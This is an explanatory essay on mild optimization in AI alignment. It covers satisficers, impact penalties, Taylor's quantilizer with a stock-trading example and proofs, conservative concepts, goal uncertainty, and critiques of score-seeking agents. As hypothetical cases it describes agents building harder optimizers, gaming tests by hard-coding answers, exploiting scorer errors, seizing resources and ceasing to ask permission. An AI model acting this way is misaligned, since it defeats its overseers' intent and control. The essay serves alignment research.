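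In a 2017 post, Armstrong describes a satisficer with both a lower and an upper bound on its expected score, which does not turn into a maximizer, at least not directly. He presents it as a curiosity with no direct use. The upper bound would not rule out extreme plans. If the AI with the cauldron had to keep its expected score between 0.95 and 0.99, it could flood the workshop with 97 percent probability and otherwise do nothing.

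A ban on building maximizers would have to define what counts as one. A full copy of the AI with a different decision rule clearly would, but Yudkowsky also mentions much simpler devices, such as a thermostat, which adds a little optimization to the world by pushing a room towards a particular temperature. A satisficer might build many things between a thermostat and a second AI that would optimize harder for its goal than the satisficer does.

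Limiting the agent's effort would not help either. The agent might build another AI to do its work, as a clever and lazy enough person might, because that takes limited effort and saves much more. Yudkowsky therefore wants the optimization done by anything the agent creates to count against the agent. Building a second AI that optimizes hard should never qualify as a mild solution, however easy it is, but building an equally mild one might. In his 2016 list of open problems, he asks for a definition of mildness that captures what we mean by not trying too hard and rules out building agents that try harder. He thought Taylor's quantilizer made some progress on the second requirement.

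### Low impact and mildness

Yudkowsky's other partial remedy, low impact, would have stopped the flood for a different reason. In Arbital's *Low impact*, he explains the hope that "big" is a simpler concept than "bad", since what counts as bad depends on everything we value. An agent that avoids all unnecessarily large effects would also avoid large bad ones, even if nobody had told it which effects are bad.

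In one version he considers, the designers choose a policy π₀ in which the agent does nothing. They then give every other policy π a penalty in proportion to

E[distance between (o | π₀) and (o | π)],

where o is the outcome and the distance measures how different two outcomes are. Flooding a workshop moves far more water than filling a cauldron requires, so the flood would receive a larger penalty.

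Reducing this penalty as far as possible can also go wrong, because the impact measure is itself a proxy and its minimum can lie at a strange extreme, just as the maximum of U can. Yudkowsky imagines asking such an agent to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. It might kill enough people to keep the world's annual number of deaths where it would have been without the cure, or spread across other galaxies to hold everything outside human bodies as close as possible to its expected state. Taylor and colleagues describe a smaller failure, in which a system builds a house for its operator and then keeps the operator out because living there would affect the operator's career and the local economy.

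An agent can be low-impact without being mild, because it can prefer low-impact outcomes and still optimize as hard as possible for its preferences, including the preference for low impact. A mild agent would reduce its impact to a reasonable level and stop, so it would be less likely to find a flaw in how its designers measured impact.

Yudkowsky also warns that mildness alone is not enough. An agent that "merely optimizes mildly" might still find an easy solution that turns the galaxies into pink cars. For a very capable AI, releasing one self-replicating painting machine could be less trouble than painting a car by hand. A rule against trying too hard would allow this, but a working penalty on impact would not.

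An agent with both properties could still misread its task. Yudkowsky concedes on LessWrong that ambiguous instructions would still be a severe problem with limited optimization, and that some bizarre ways to satisfy a goal have little effect on the world. The printed picture of a sandwich in MIRI's lunch example is probably one of these, since it is easy to make and changes very little. MIRI separately studied conservative concepts, which would exclude atypical examples of whatever the user asked for.

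Yudkowsky preferred a mild agent with a penalty on impact and a small goal that it can clearly achieve. He thought such an agent might just paint the car and stop. He borrowed the reasoning from computer security, where engineers try to make each part safe and then design the rest as if that part were flawed anyway. Mildness reduces the strain on the other parts if one of them is faulty. He did not think it excused designers from fixing known flaws.

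Christiano disagreed about how to reach this goal. In comments on the 2016 list, he wrote that he would rather have people reject plans with huge side effects and let the AI learn from their judgments. He thought it odd to start by solving such problems by hand, before finding out which ones a learning system would struggle with.

### Mildness as a research problem

MIRI's 2016 agenda tried to turn the idea into a research topic for machine learning. Taylor and colleagues begin with three systems that try too hard. The first makes paperclips, using every resource and trick it can find to make as many as physically possible. The second has to make only 1,000, but goes to the same lengths to be certain that it has made them and that its sensors are working. The third has a penalty for side effects, so it does everything it can to stop bystanders from noticing what it is doing. Taylor and colleagues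 would like each system to achieve its goal pretty well with pretty high probability, using plans that are clever enough but not as clever as possible.

They observe that many AI systems of the time were already mild, but only because they lacked the resources and ability to optimize harder. Developers could rely on this less as systems improved.

Ordinary engineering offered some precedents. Makers of computer games often limit how far ahead a chess program can search, because at full strength it would beat any human player. They want a program that challenges the player without being too hard to beat, but that goal is difficult to specify, so they limit the search instead.

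Early stopping is a closer parallel. When developers train a model on a set of examples, its accuracy on new data usually improves for a while and can then get worse, because the model starts to fit accidental features of the examples. Developers can avoid this by ending training early. Accuracy on the training examples is a proxy for accuracy on new data, which is what the developers want.

Taylor and colleagues call early stopping an ad hoc form of mild optimization. It works well because developers can use held-out data to see when further training begins to do harm. To know when a powerful agent should stop, they would need a similar way to check V, and if they could measure V that well, they could probably use the measurement to write a better goal.

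Another parallel is regularization, in which developers add a penalty to a model's score so that it settles on a less extreme solution. A similar penalty could discourage a system from optimizing too hard, but it would require a measure of how hard the system is optimizing, and Taylor and colleagues say it wasn't clear how to measure this. They mention measures of something like the capacity to optimize, including Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's "universal intelligence" metric, but knew of no attempt to use one for this purpose. Capacity also isn't quite the right quantity, because we would like a very able system to be able to do a small job without much effort.

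Their suggestions for further work were modest. Researchers could look for a penalty on displays of intelligence that leads a system to finish its task quickly and with little waste, rather than just act less intelligently. They could also build environments like classic Atari games, with deliberate glitches that a very clever sequence of moves would exploit, and look for methods that score well without using the glitches.

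Such games would test whether a system leaves loopholes alone. They would show less about whether it builds something that optimizes harder, which Yudkowsky considered the key difficulty. He expected that problem to be hard to reproduce in a toy model or in the machine learning of the time, and preferred to study it mathematically, using agents assumed to have unlimited computing power. The agenda suggested that research on systems with no incentive to modify themselves or hand computation to the outside world might help. If that research succeeded, developers might be able to adjust a system's abilities until it could achieve only good-enough results, without worrying that it would acquire more resources and begin to maximize.

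Taylor and colleagues also proposed to extend the quantilizer to cases where it is difficult to specify the base distribution.

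## The case for sampling from the best of a trusted set of actions

A satisficer's safety depends on which acceptable plan it happens to find first. Taylor's quantilizer relies less on luck because its designers supply the base distribution γ and a fraction q between 0 and 1.

### How a quantilizer chooses

A q-quantilizer follows this procedure:

1. Rank the actions by their expected score on the proxy U.
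2. Starting from the top, keep actions until their probabilities under γ add up to q.
3. Pick one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to γ.

q is a fraction of γ's probability, not of the number of actions. A million strange plans that people almost never choose may together take up less of the top 1 percent than one common plan.

The quantilizer takes action a with probability Q(a). For a kept action, Q(a) = γ(a)/q, and for a dropped action it is zero. An action that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability.

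MIRI gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash. In the table, which uses invented numbers, γ is how often human traders would choose each of five plans, and U is the plan's expected profit in thousands of dollars.

| Plan | U | γ (q = 1) | q = 0.2 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause a crash and bet on it | 500 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
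| Exploit a price gap between exchanges | 12 | 9.9% | 49.5% | 99% | 90% | 0 |
| Research companies and pick shares | 8 | 20% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy an index fund | 5 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold cash | 0 | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected profit | | 4.8 | 12.4 | 16.9 | 60.8 | 500 |

At q = 0.2, the agent keeps the top two plans, which make up 10 percent of γ, and half of the 20 percent assigned to picking shares. It then multiplies each kept probability by five so that they add up to 1.

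At q = 1, the agent samples from γ itself, so it imitates human traders. As q shrinks towards 0, the agent ends up choosing the best-scoring action that γ allows. In the table this happens at q = 0.001, when the agent causes a crash every time. Even then it maximizes only within γ's support, the set of actions to which γ gives some probability. An unrestricted maximizer might find a sixth plan that no trader would try.

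The scores matter only for the ranking. If the crash paid 500 million dollars instead of 500,000, it would still be at the top, and every probability in the table would stay the same. However badly U overrates an action, the error can at most move the action to the top of the list, where it becomes 1/q times as likely as before.

An agent that can draw samples from γ can approximate the procedure without listing every action. For a 1 percent quantilizer, it could draw 1,000 actions, score them all, and pick one of the best ten at random. This becomes impractical if q is one in a billion. The agent would then need a more efficient way to find good actions while preserving their relative probabilities under γ, and there seems to be no general method for that. LessWrong's page on quantilization describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

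### The bound on hidden cost

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning the harm it does that U leaves out. Nobody needs to know what c is. One way to define it uses the true goal V and compares each action with doing nothing:

c(a) = max{0, E[V | do nothing] − E[V | a]}.

An action that makes things worse by V has a cost equal to the damage, and an action that improves things has a cost of zero.

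The quantilizer never makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. Kept actions become exactly 1/q times as likely, the action at the cutoff gets no more than that, and dropped actions get nothing. So Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action, and therefore

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) · E_γ[c].

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the expected hidden cost of sampling from γ. That factor is 10 for a quantilizer that uses the top 10 percent and 100 for one that uses the top 1 percent. The derivation works for any c that is never negative. If some costs were negative, replacing Q(a) with the larger number γ(a)/q could reduce the total, so the result might not be an upper bound.

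Suppose that γ gives a probability of one in a million to a disastrous action that causes 1,000 units of hidden harm, and that no other action causes any. Sampling from γ then causes 0.001 units of hidden harm in expectation. A 1 percent quantilizer takes the disastrous action with a probability of at most one in 10,000, so its expected hidden harm is at most 0.1 units. A maximizer that ranks the action first always takes it and causes all 1,000 units.

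The 0.1 is a worst case that applies only if the disastrous action scores in the top 1 percent. If it scores lower, the quantilizer never takes it. But if q is one in a million, the bound rises to 1,000, and a quantilizer that ranks the disaster first causes it every time, just as the maximizer does.

### Why no other rule gets a higher score for the same protection

Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected U of all strategies P that offer the same guarantee, which is that E_P[c] ≤ (1/q) · E_γ[c] for every non-negative cost function c.

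The proof first shows that the guarantee limits the probability of each action a to at most γ(a)/q, where γ is the base distribution. Suppose a strategy P gave some action a* a higher probability than γ(a*)/q. If the cost is 1 for a* and 0 for every other action, the expected cost is P(a*) under the strategy and γ(a*) under the base distribution. The first is more than 1/q times the second, which violates the guarantee, since the guarantee must hold for every cost function.

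The agent must therefore distribute a total probability of 1 among the actions, each of which has a cap. To maximize its expected score, it should give the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until none is left. The caps of the actions it has filled add up to 1 exactly when their probabilities under γ add up to q, so the result is the quantilizer. Any other strategy gives some probability to an action while a higher-scoring one is still below its cap. Moving that probability to the higher-scoring action would raise the expected score without breaking the guarantee.

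In the trading example with q = 0.2, the caps are 0.5 percent for the crash and 49.5 percent for the price gap, and both plans are at their caps. Moving one percentage point of probability from the price gap to picking shares would lower expected profit by 40 dollars. It would not improve the guarantee, because the crash would still be five times as likely as under γ.

The random choice is essential. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that an agent that instead picks the single action with the best weighted sum of U and similarity to human behavior can cause unlimited hidden harm. If γ spreads its probability over a trillion nearly equivalent actions, each has a probability of about one in a trillion, and an agent that settles on one of them makes it a trillion times as likely. With a continuous range of actions, each exact action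 has a probability of zero, so there is no limit on this increase.

A penalty on the agent's whole strategy can work better than a penalty on single actions. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* considers an agent that maximizes its score minus a penalty for straying from a base distribution. The penalty uses the Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and has an adjustable parameter α. When α is infinite, the divergence depends only on the largest ratio between an action's probability under the agent's strategy and its probability under the base distribution, and the best strategy is approximately a quantilizer. A limit on the divergence is looser when α is smaller, because it can allow a few actions to become far more likely as long as the rest stay close to the base distribution.

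Some readers have wondered why a quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring actions, since those seem the most likely to exploit an error in U. One answer, given in the discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, is that Taylor's assumption limits the average hidden cost under γ without specifying which actions carry it. With q = 0.2, a trading agent that replaced the crash with more share-picking would lose about $2,500 of expected profit, and its guarantee would be no better, because the hidden cost might be in the price-gap plan instead.

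If the designers assume that U gets worse faster towards the top of the ranking, cutting off the top can be the better rule. This assumption is close to Yudkowsky's edge claim. Someone who accepts that claim believes more about hidden costs than Taylor's theorem uses, so the standard quantilizer might not be their best design.

### An adversary who moves second

The cost bound can also be read as the solution to a game, as in Taylor's January 2016 post on Goodhart's law. In this reading, the hidden cost c is the whole gap between the proxy U and the true goal V, so V = U − c. U then never underrates an action, and it overrates actions by at most k on average under γ.

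The agent announces its strategy P, which assigns a probability to each action. The adversary sees P, but not which action the agent will draw, and then decides where to put the hidden cost. The average cost under γ can't exceed k. The adversary can therefore put a cost of k/γ(a) on a single action a, which is very large if a is rare under γ. The agent takes that action with probability P(a), so it loses k · P(a)/γ(a) on average. The adversary will therefore choose the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor relative to γ.

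Suppose k = 1 in the trading example. An agent that always causes a crash has raised the probability of that plan a thousandfold. The adversary gives the crash a cost of 1,000, and the agent ends up with 500 − 1,000 = −500. A quantilizer raises no probability by more than 1/q, so it is sure of at least

E_Q[V] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q.

With q = 0.2, this comes to 12.4 − 5 = 7.4. Imitating the human traders guarantees only 3.8, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 guarantees −39. The best guarantee is about 7.6, at q = 0.3. Since no strategy has a higher expected U than a quantilizer for a given limit on the ratios, if the agent acts at all, its best strategy in this game is always a quantilizer for some q. If k were 10, even the best guarantee would be negative, and the agent should not act if it has that option.

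Yudkowsky gives a variant of this reading on Arbital, with outcomes in place of actions. The base distribution is what would happen if the agent did nothing, and the adversary can make an outcome very bad if it is improbable under that distribution. An agent that steers towards one particular outcome gives the adversary an easy target. Yudkowsky concludes that a quantilizer will actively avoid narrowing down the future too much, even when narrowing it could reach a region of very high utility. He saw this as a drawback because, if good long-run outcomes are very improbable given the way things are now, a quantilizer would apparently aim for something short of them.

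The guarantee doesn't depend on a real adversary, because if it holds against the worst placement of the cost, it holds against every other placement too. Assuming the worst placement is too pessimistic in many settings, since hidden costs aren't chosen to defeat a particular strategy. Designers could instead guard only against cost functions that a machine-learning system can learn. This also suggests a way to train a quantilizer, in which one model generates costs and another searches for actions that do well against them.

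The pessimism is easier to defend for a very capable agent with a flawed goal. Its search for a high U favors actions that U overrates, and U can overrate rare actions by a very large amount. The search can therefore cause much of the harm an adversary would, even if no one intends it.

### Unforeseen options and extreme ones

The designer of a quantilizer has to show that the average hidden harm from sampling from γ is small, whereas the designer of a maximizer has to rule out every higher-scoring policy the agent might find. If γ is what people already do in the same job, years of experience may support the claim that this average is small. The bound then covers even options the designer never thought of, because the proof doesn't depend on anyone having anticipated them.

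The bound also covers whole classes of actions. If people would choose a plan from a dangerous class in 1 of every 100,000 decisions, a 1 percent quantilizer will do so in at most 1 of every 1,000, however many plans the class contains. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), one advantage of quantilization is that designers can rely on a class of actions without trusting any particular action in it.

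Quantilization helps with Yudkowsky's example of an AI that turns to another drug whenever its programmers forbid one. A quantilizer that imitates doctors would not need a list of forbidden drugs. Doctors very rarely plan to drug people into happiness, so all such plans together have a low probability under γ, including those nobody has invented yet.

The protection against edge instantiation is more conditional, because a quantilizer makes extreme options rare only if they are rare under γ. If γ consists of things people do to make others smile, it gives almost no probability to manufacturing microscopic smiley faces, and the quantilizer will hardly ever try it. But if γ were spread evenly over every face design a computer can generate, tiny faces might be common, and an agent that keeps the top 1 percent by number of faces per kilogram would keep the tiniest.

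People who are already chasing the proxy are a poor source for γ, because extreme options have become normal among them. Suppose that when the rat bounty in Hanoi begins, one household in 1,000 would breed rats. An agent that samples from the top 10 percent of household behavior, ranked by expected tails, would breed rats 1 percent of the time. If breeding has spread to one household in ten a year later, and the agent takes its γ from households at that point, breeding fills the whole top 10 percent and the agent breeds rats every time.

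### Cancer, resources and targeted impact

MIRI's announcement applies the idea to two dangers. In one, designers ask an AI to cure cancer, and their imperfect U rewards it for lowering the cancer rate. The AI could do this by giving people another fatal illness that kills them before they develop cancer. A maximizer adopts this plan if it scores highest. A quantilizer is less likely to, as long as γ gives the plan a very low probability. If only one in a billion of the plans that medical researchers might propose is like this, an agent that samples from the top 0.1 percent will choose one at most once in a million decisions.

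The other danger is that a very capable AI may have an incentive to seize resources whatever its goal is, because money, energy and computing power help with almost anything. A maximizer has this incentive in every decision. A quantilizer is less likely to choose such strategies if they are improbable under γ.

How much quantilization rules out depends on what people ordinarily do. People rarely seize power stations, but they routinely raise funds, hire staff and buy more computers. A quantilizer based on human behavior could do a lot of these routine things, and somewhat more often than the people it is based on, because such actions tend to score well.

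The cap applies to good actions as well as bad ones, so a quantilizer is also unlikely to find a rare and brilliant solution. Taylor tries to relax this limit with "targeted impact", in which the designers require the agent to have a low impact only within a specified domain. MIRI's announcement suggests that this might bring a disproportionate share of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional increase in the drawbacks.

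A simple model shows how that could happen. Suppose an AI designs batteries for a company, and each of its actions consists of a design x and everything else, y, such as the messages it sends and the equipment it uses. If the hidden cost depends only on y, the AI needs to obey the cap only for y. It can choose whatever x scores highest, even a design that no human engineer would have thought of. The earlier derivation of the cost bound still holds, with y in place of a.

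The weakness of this arrangement is that a battery may catch fire, which puts the hidden cost in x, where the agent maximizes without restriction. To use targeted impact safely, designers have to know in advance which parts of an action can do harm, which is part of the foresight that an ordinary quantilizer makes unnecessary.

Taylor and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with measures of impact, using the example of an AI that has to build a house for a homeless family. The AI should not tear down the neighbors' houses for materials, but it should be free to improve the family's prospects, even though that is a large effect, because it is the purpose of the job.

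### The limits Taylor stated

Taylor acknowledged that the design's behavior depends strongly on γ, and that a poor choice can make it either unsafe or useless. The article on Rényi divergence illustrates the second problem with an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a human would. The AI trains a model to imitate how a person fills in the grid, and the imitation usually gets the puzzle wrong. A quantilizer that uses this model as its γ is also unlikely to solve the puzzle, even though the AI can solve it by its own method. As a made-up example, if the imitation succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a 1 percent quantilizer succeeds at most once in 100.

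Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a similar reason for not relying on quantilizers or satisficers. According to the paper, these methods are likely to reduce performance significantly because they restrict an agent's planning uniformly, and the protection is unlikely to be worth the loss.

Designers can recover some performance by lowering q, but *Embedded Agency* describes this as turning a knob that seems to improve results while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. In the trading example, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the expected profit from 16.9 to 60.8, but most of the gain comes from the crash, whose probability rises from 1 percent to 10 percent. A designer who saw nine profitable trades in a row might well lower q again.

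Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, because the factor of 1/q can compound across decisions. MIRI was more hopeful about delegation, because building a maximizer is not necessarily a good way to quantilize.

The remaining limit is that the theorem, though it still holds, guarantees very little when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. This may be common if small actions have large consequences much later, as when a delayed train leads two people to meet. Suppose every ordinary action has distant effects worth either +1,000 or −1,000, with equal probability. A person who acts normally does no harm on average, because the effects cancel. But c counts only the harm, so the expected hidden cost under γ is 500, and the bound for a quantilizer with q = 0.5 is 1,000. In the worst case, the top half of the actions by U is exactly the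 half with harmful effects, and the agent loses 1,000 every time.

If the ranking by U is unrelated to the distant effects, they cancel for the quantilizer as well. The danger is greatest for an agent that can predict those effects, because its estimates of U may then be correlated with them. Taylor's theorem assumes that hidden effects can only be harmful. Carey later extended it to effects that may also be beneficial, and found worse results for quantilizers unless the benefit has an upper limit.

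## The case for changing the goal or the kind of agent instead

Some researchers accept much of what Yudkowsky says about maximizers but would rather improve the goal, or build agents that don't search for high scores, than rely mainly on mild optimization. Others doubt that a slightly wrong goal is as dangerous as he thinks, or that real systems will optimize for it so strongly.

### Concepts without strange edge cases

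In MIRI's 2016 agenda, Taylor and colleagues imagine showing an AI detailed 3D scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asking it to make screwdrivers. They want it to make fairly average ones, but tiny screwdrivers may be cheaper and easier to produce, and the examples may not rule them out.

Suppose that every screwdriver in the set is between 5 and 40 cm long. A simple rule, such as "a handle joined to a shaft with a shaped tip", might sort all 20,000 objects correctly. It would also accept a screwdriver one millimeter long, because nobody thought to scan one that small and label it a failure. An AI that minimizes cost would therefore shrink its screwdrivers, as the smile maximizer shrank its faces. An AI using what the agenda calls a conservative concept would stay close to the examples.

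A concept can also be too narrow. In the extreme case, the AI accepts only the 10,000 screwdrivers it has seen. It can't copy any of them to the precision of the scans, so it reports that it can't make a screwdriver.

The obvious methods have trouble avoiding both extremes. Designers could train a classifier and ask for the object it most confidently labels a screwdriver, but this search tends to find objects that the classifier mislabels. People could label those objects correctly and retrain the classifier, but Taylor and colleagues note that people find such objects hard to judge, and that many models can still be fooled after this kind of training. Designers could instead train one system to make screwdrivers and another to tell them from the originals, but the second system's task may be too easy. If the first system lacks the exact shade of paint on the originals, the second can reject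 everything it makes.

Taylor and colleagues suggest counting only unambiguous cases as screwdrivers, which requires a system that can recognize ambiguity. They are not sure what a reasonable conservative concept would be, or whether such concepts form a natural category.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes conservatism as a direct way to address unforeseen maxima. It resembles the quantilizer's base distribution γ, since both keep an agent near things people already know. But a conservative concept of a screwdriver restricts only the product. An AI told to make as many as possible could still cover the planet with factories that make ordinary screwdrivers. Yudkowsky therefore wanted both conservative goals and conservative strategies, combined with mild optimization and tasks of limited scope.

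### Agents that know they might be wrong

An agent that can recognize ambiguity could also ask about it. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable in which the US Army trains a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. It does suspiciously well, and the researchers discover that all the Soviet tanks were photographed on a sunny day and all the American tanks on a cloudy one. The network has learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A better system would notice that it had never seen a Soviet tank under clouds and ask for help. In active learning, a system keeps several hypotheses that fit its data and requests the label that would distinguish between them. Here it could request the label for a picture of an American tank in sunshine, which would rule out the brightness hypothesis.

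Russell would apply the same idea to an agent's goals. In his proposal, the agent tries to satisfy human preferences that it doesn't know at first and must infer from what people do. One formal version, which the agenda cites, is a cooperative game in which a person and an agent both try to maximize the person's value function, but only the person knows that function. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which Russell wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, extends the approach to goals that designers write by hand. The agent treats the written goal as evidence about what the designers wanted in the situations they had in mind.

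The designers of a delivery robot might reward short trips and test it only on paved streets. Their goal leaves out flower beds, so a maximizer will drive through one if that saves two minutes. A robot that is uncertain about what its designers want reasons that they would have written the same goal whether or not they cared about flowers, because the tests didn't include any.

Suppose the shortcut earns 2 points, and the damage is equally likely to subtract 50 points or none. Driving through then scores 2 − ½ · 50 = −23 on average, and going around scores 0. If asking subtracts half a point and the robot takes the shortcut only with permission, asking scores ½ · 2 − 0.5 = 0.5 on average, so the robot asks.

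This good behavior depends on the robot's doubt. Once it is 99.9 percent sure that the flowers don't matter, driving through is worth 2 − 0.05 = 1.95, while asking is worth only about 1.5, so it stops asking and maximizes. If it is wrong, the flowers fare no better than they would with the original maximizer, and by then its designers may have given it more freedom because it used to ask.

An agent can reason well from poor assumptions and become confidently wrong. Taylor and colleagues point out that a Bayesian system, which assigns probabilities to its hypotheses, is unsure about the right things only if it has the right variables. The tank classifier, for example, needs a variable for how much the light matters. If the robot's hypotheses about human preferences concern only travel time and pedestrians, more evidence will make it more certain of whichever hypothesis fits best but will never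 lead it to consider flowers.

Some statistical methods limit overconfidence by producing a set of possible answers that contains the true one about 95 percent of the time, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. But that is little reassurance if a single error could be catastrophic. The system's own success can also make new cases stop resembling the old ones, as it would if the Soviets learned about the classifier and began to disguise their tanks.

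Human feedback can also mislead in a more systematic way. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions, whether written by people or learned, often combine what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. For example, a clinic's managers may reward an AI for booking appointments because they believe appointments make people healthier. The AI could learn that appointments are good in themselves and fill the clinic with healthy people, and more feedback of the same kind would only strengthen that belief.

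Yudkowsky sees unforeseen maxima as one reason to have agents learn their goals, but he calls this only one ingredient of a solution. He warns on Arbital that a large, complicated learned goal can still have its maximum somewhere nobody foresaw, especially after the agent becomes more capable. This is a reason to limit optimization even when the goal is learned. Goal learning and limited optimization can be combined, since a quantilizer could rank actions by their expected score under a goal it is unsure about.

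If missing information about V causes most of the trouble, an agent that has varied examples and often asks questions should be able to search harder without doing worse. People who blame the search itself would instead expect new failures in stranger places as the search gets stronger, even with very good examples.

### Agents that do not hunt for high marks

Some alignment researchers object to a design that many of the warnings and remedies assume. One part of the AI proposes plans, another part scores them, and the AI aims to find the plan with the highest score. The scorer could be a formula, a trained model, or a prediction of what a wise person would conclude after years of thought. These researchers doubt that anyone will build a good enough scorer, because a search for high scores is also a search for plans that the scorer overrates.

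The statistical part of their argument is the optimizer's curse. Suppose all the plans are equally good, but each score contains a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The top-scoring plan will then look about 1.5 points better than it is if there are 10 plans, 3.2 points better if there are 1,000, and 4.9 points better if there are a million.

An agent that understands the scorer can do much more damage, because it can look for errors on purpose. If plans can be almost anything, the highest-scoring one may be a piece of text that exploits an error in the scorer and has nothing to do with the task. The critics don't expect simple tasks to be much safer, since a scorer for plans to plant one flower could be as easy to fool as a scorer for plans to make humanity happy.

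Proponents of this approach conclude that the AI has the wrong aim. It is like a cook who wants good reviews, rather than one who wants to serve good food and reads reviews to learn how. While they are learning, both cooks may make the same dishes. Later, the cook who wants good reviews learns that giving the reviewer a free bottle of wine improves the review, and stops worrying about the food. The other cook can still misjudge a dish, but has no reason to look for bad dishes that taste good only because of some quirk of the palate.

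An AI like the cook who wants to serve good food would use its values to decide which plans to consider. It could compare a few promising ones and choose among them without looking for the highest-scoring plan of all. Its values wouldn't need to be perfect, just as two gardeners can both keep good gardens even if one cares a little more about roses and the other about vegetables. On this view, a goal has to be flawless only if an agent searches everywhere for its maximum, and avoiding that search would be better than weakening it with a quantilizer.

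A related argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system with a numerical reward. Reward strengthens the tendencies that led to it, so the system need not come to want reward, though people often assume it will. If a robot earns reward for folding shirts, training may strengthen its tendencies to notice shirts and fold them, without making it think about reward. Similarly, natural selection favored people who left many descendants, but it did not make people want as many descendants as possible, as their use of contraception shows.

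Supporters of this argument accept that it has limits. It doesn't apply to an agent explicitly built to predict and maximize reward. It is also weaker for language models, which are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning might strengthen an existing tendency to seek it. Experiments on trained models have begun to test how often this happens.

A system can cause the same kind of trouble without wanting reward. Suppose a model earns reward when its program passes a set of tests, and it finds that it can pass them by writing the expected answers into the program. Training will then strengthen that trick even if the model never thinks about reward, so the model learns to do something other than what its developers wanted.

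Skeptics also point out that both designs rely on people for information about what is good. Developers may fail to build a perfect scorer, but they may also fail to give an AI exactly the value they intended, and it isn't obvious which failure would be worse in practice. An agent with good values could also deceive itself, as when someone who wants an expensive car decides it would be a sound investment. Supporters concede this but expect a reflective agent to try to avoid such mistakes, whereas an agent that wants high scores would seek them out.

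Yudkowsky bet that Christiano's approval-based agents would end up maximizing something, and the critics of scoring share part of his worry. An agent that can only choose among a few simple moves has little room to trick the person who approves them, but if each action can be several paragraphs of text, a capable agent may find text that wins approval for bad reasons.

One could test this view by giving the shirt-folding robot a choice between folding shirts without reward and getting the reward without folding any. The robot will fold the shirts if training has made folding its goal, and take the reward if that is what it wants. Edge instantiation alone doesn't predict which it will choose, because it concerns what happens once an agent has a goal, not which goal training will produce.

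### Goals that are nearly right

A more basic objection is that small errors in a goal may matter less than Yudkowsky claims. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, notes that people probably have somewhat different values even after long reflection, so human values cover a region instead of a single point. If an AI's values fell within that region, a future it shaped would seem no worse in expectation than one shaped by other people. A larger region includes agents with worse values who behave well because society gives them reasons to, as it does for many humans. To predict disaster, one therefore has to show that an AI's values will be too far from human values, not just imperfect, and Grace says that nobody knows how far is too far.

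Grace also questions what Yudkowsky means by "fragile". In one of his examples, leaving boredom out of a goal could lead to a future that repeats a single perfect moment forever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet image generators hardly ever leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might leave it out, just as a person listing human values from memory might forget boredom. Systems that learn from large amounts of data tend to make smaller errors, and she has trouble thinking of a slight error in a goal that would be catastrophic.

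The best reply is that an error can be small for every option or small only on average. Suppose U is within ε of V for every option. An agent that maximizes U then loses at most 2ε of V, because U overrates the chosen option by at most ε and underrates the best option by at most ε. But suppose U is almost exactly right for 999,999 options and overrates one worthless option by 1,000 points. The average error is about 0.001, yet a maximizer will choose the worthless option if no other option scores as high. Theorems about imperfect proxies give more precise conditions for each case.

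Training usually reduces errors on cases like those in the training data, but it doesn't reliably remove rare, large errors. More data won't help if the people who label it make the same mistake every time. In MIRI's lunch example, people who can't tell a printed sandwich from a real one will label both as lunch.

The face generators are also a doubtful precedent for maximizing. They produce images that resemble the photographs they learned from, whereas searching for the image that a face detector rates highest usually produces something that doesn't look like a face. Grace's example therefore supports Taylor's approach at least as well as it supports confidence in learned goals, because the generators do well by sampling from a distribution they have learned. They also share a drawback with Taylor's approach, since there are no examples to imitate of things that nobody has done before.

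### How hard real systems push

Grace also objects to the idea of a maximizer because real systems only approximate one, and to very different degrees. Grace describes a range from an ordinary thermostat, to one that also controls the windows, to a system that builds a vast mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Many useful systems could stay near the thermostat end. A robot with a huge number of fixed responses, such as which way to move when it is in the hallway, might tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to do it.

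Grace adds that customers have a reason to prefer such systems. If maximizers do terrible things whenever their goals are slightly off, they will also cause many smaller problems for the people who use them. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace expects the market to favor systems that are more goal-directed than is best for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the customers, but she sees no reason to expect extremely goal-directed ones.

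Grace doubts that a system with inconsistent preferences could always correct itself until it became a maximizer. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and decides to value them the same as pears, its preferences still go in a circle. Even a true maximizer may have little use for enormous power if its goal is short-term. For example, a player who cares only about winning a timed game of chess shouldn't spend the time raising money for better chess lessons.

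Critics reply that much depends on how difficult the task is. An AI can drive a car across town without inventing anything. But to achieve something all of humanity has failed to achieve, an AI must find a route people have missed, and many such routes involve gaining resources or influencing people. Competition can also make tasks harder. An AI that places election advertisements well enough to beat a human campaign will have to do better once the other side has an AI too.

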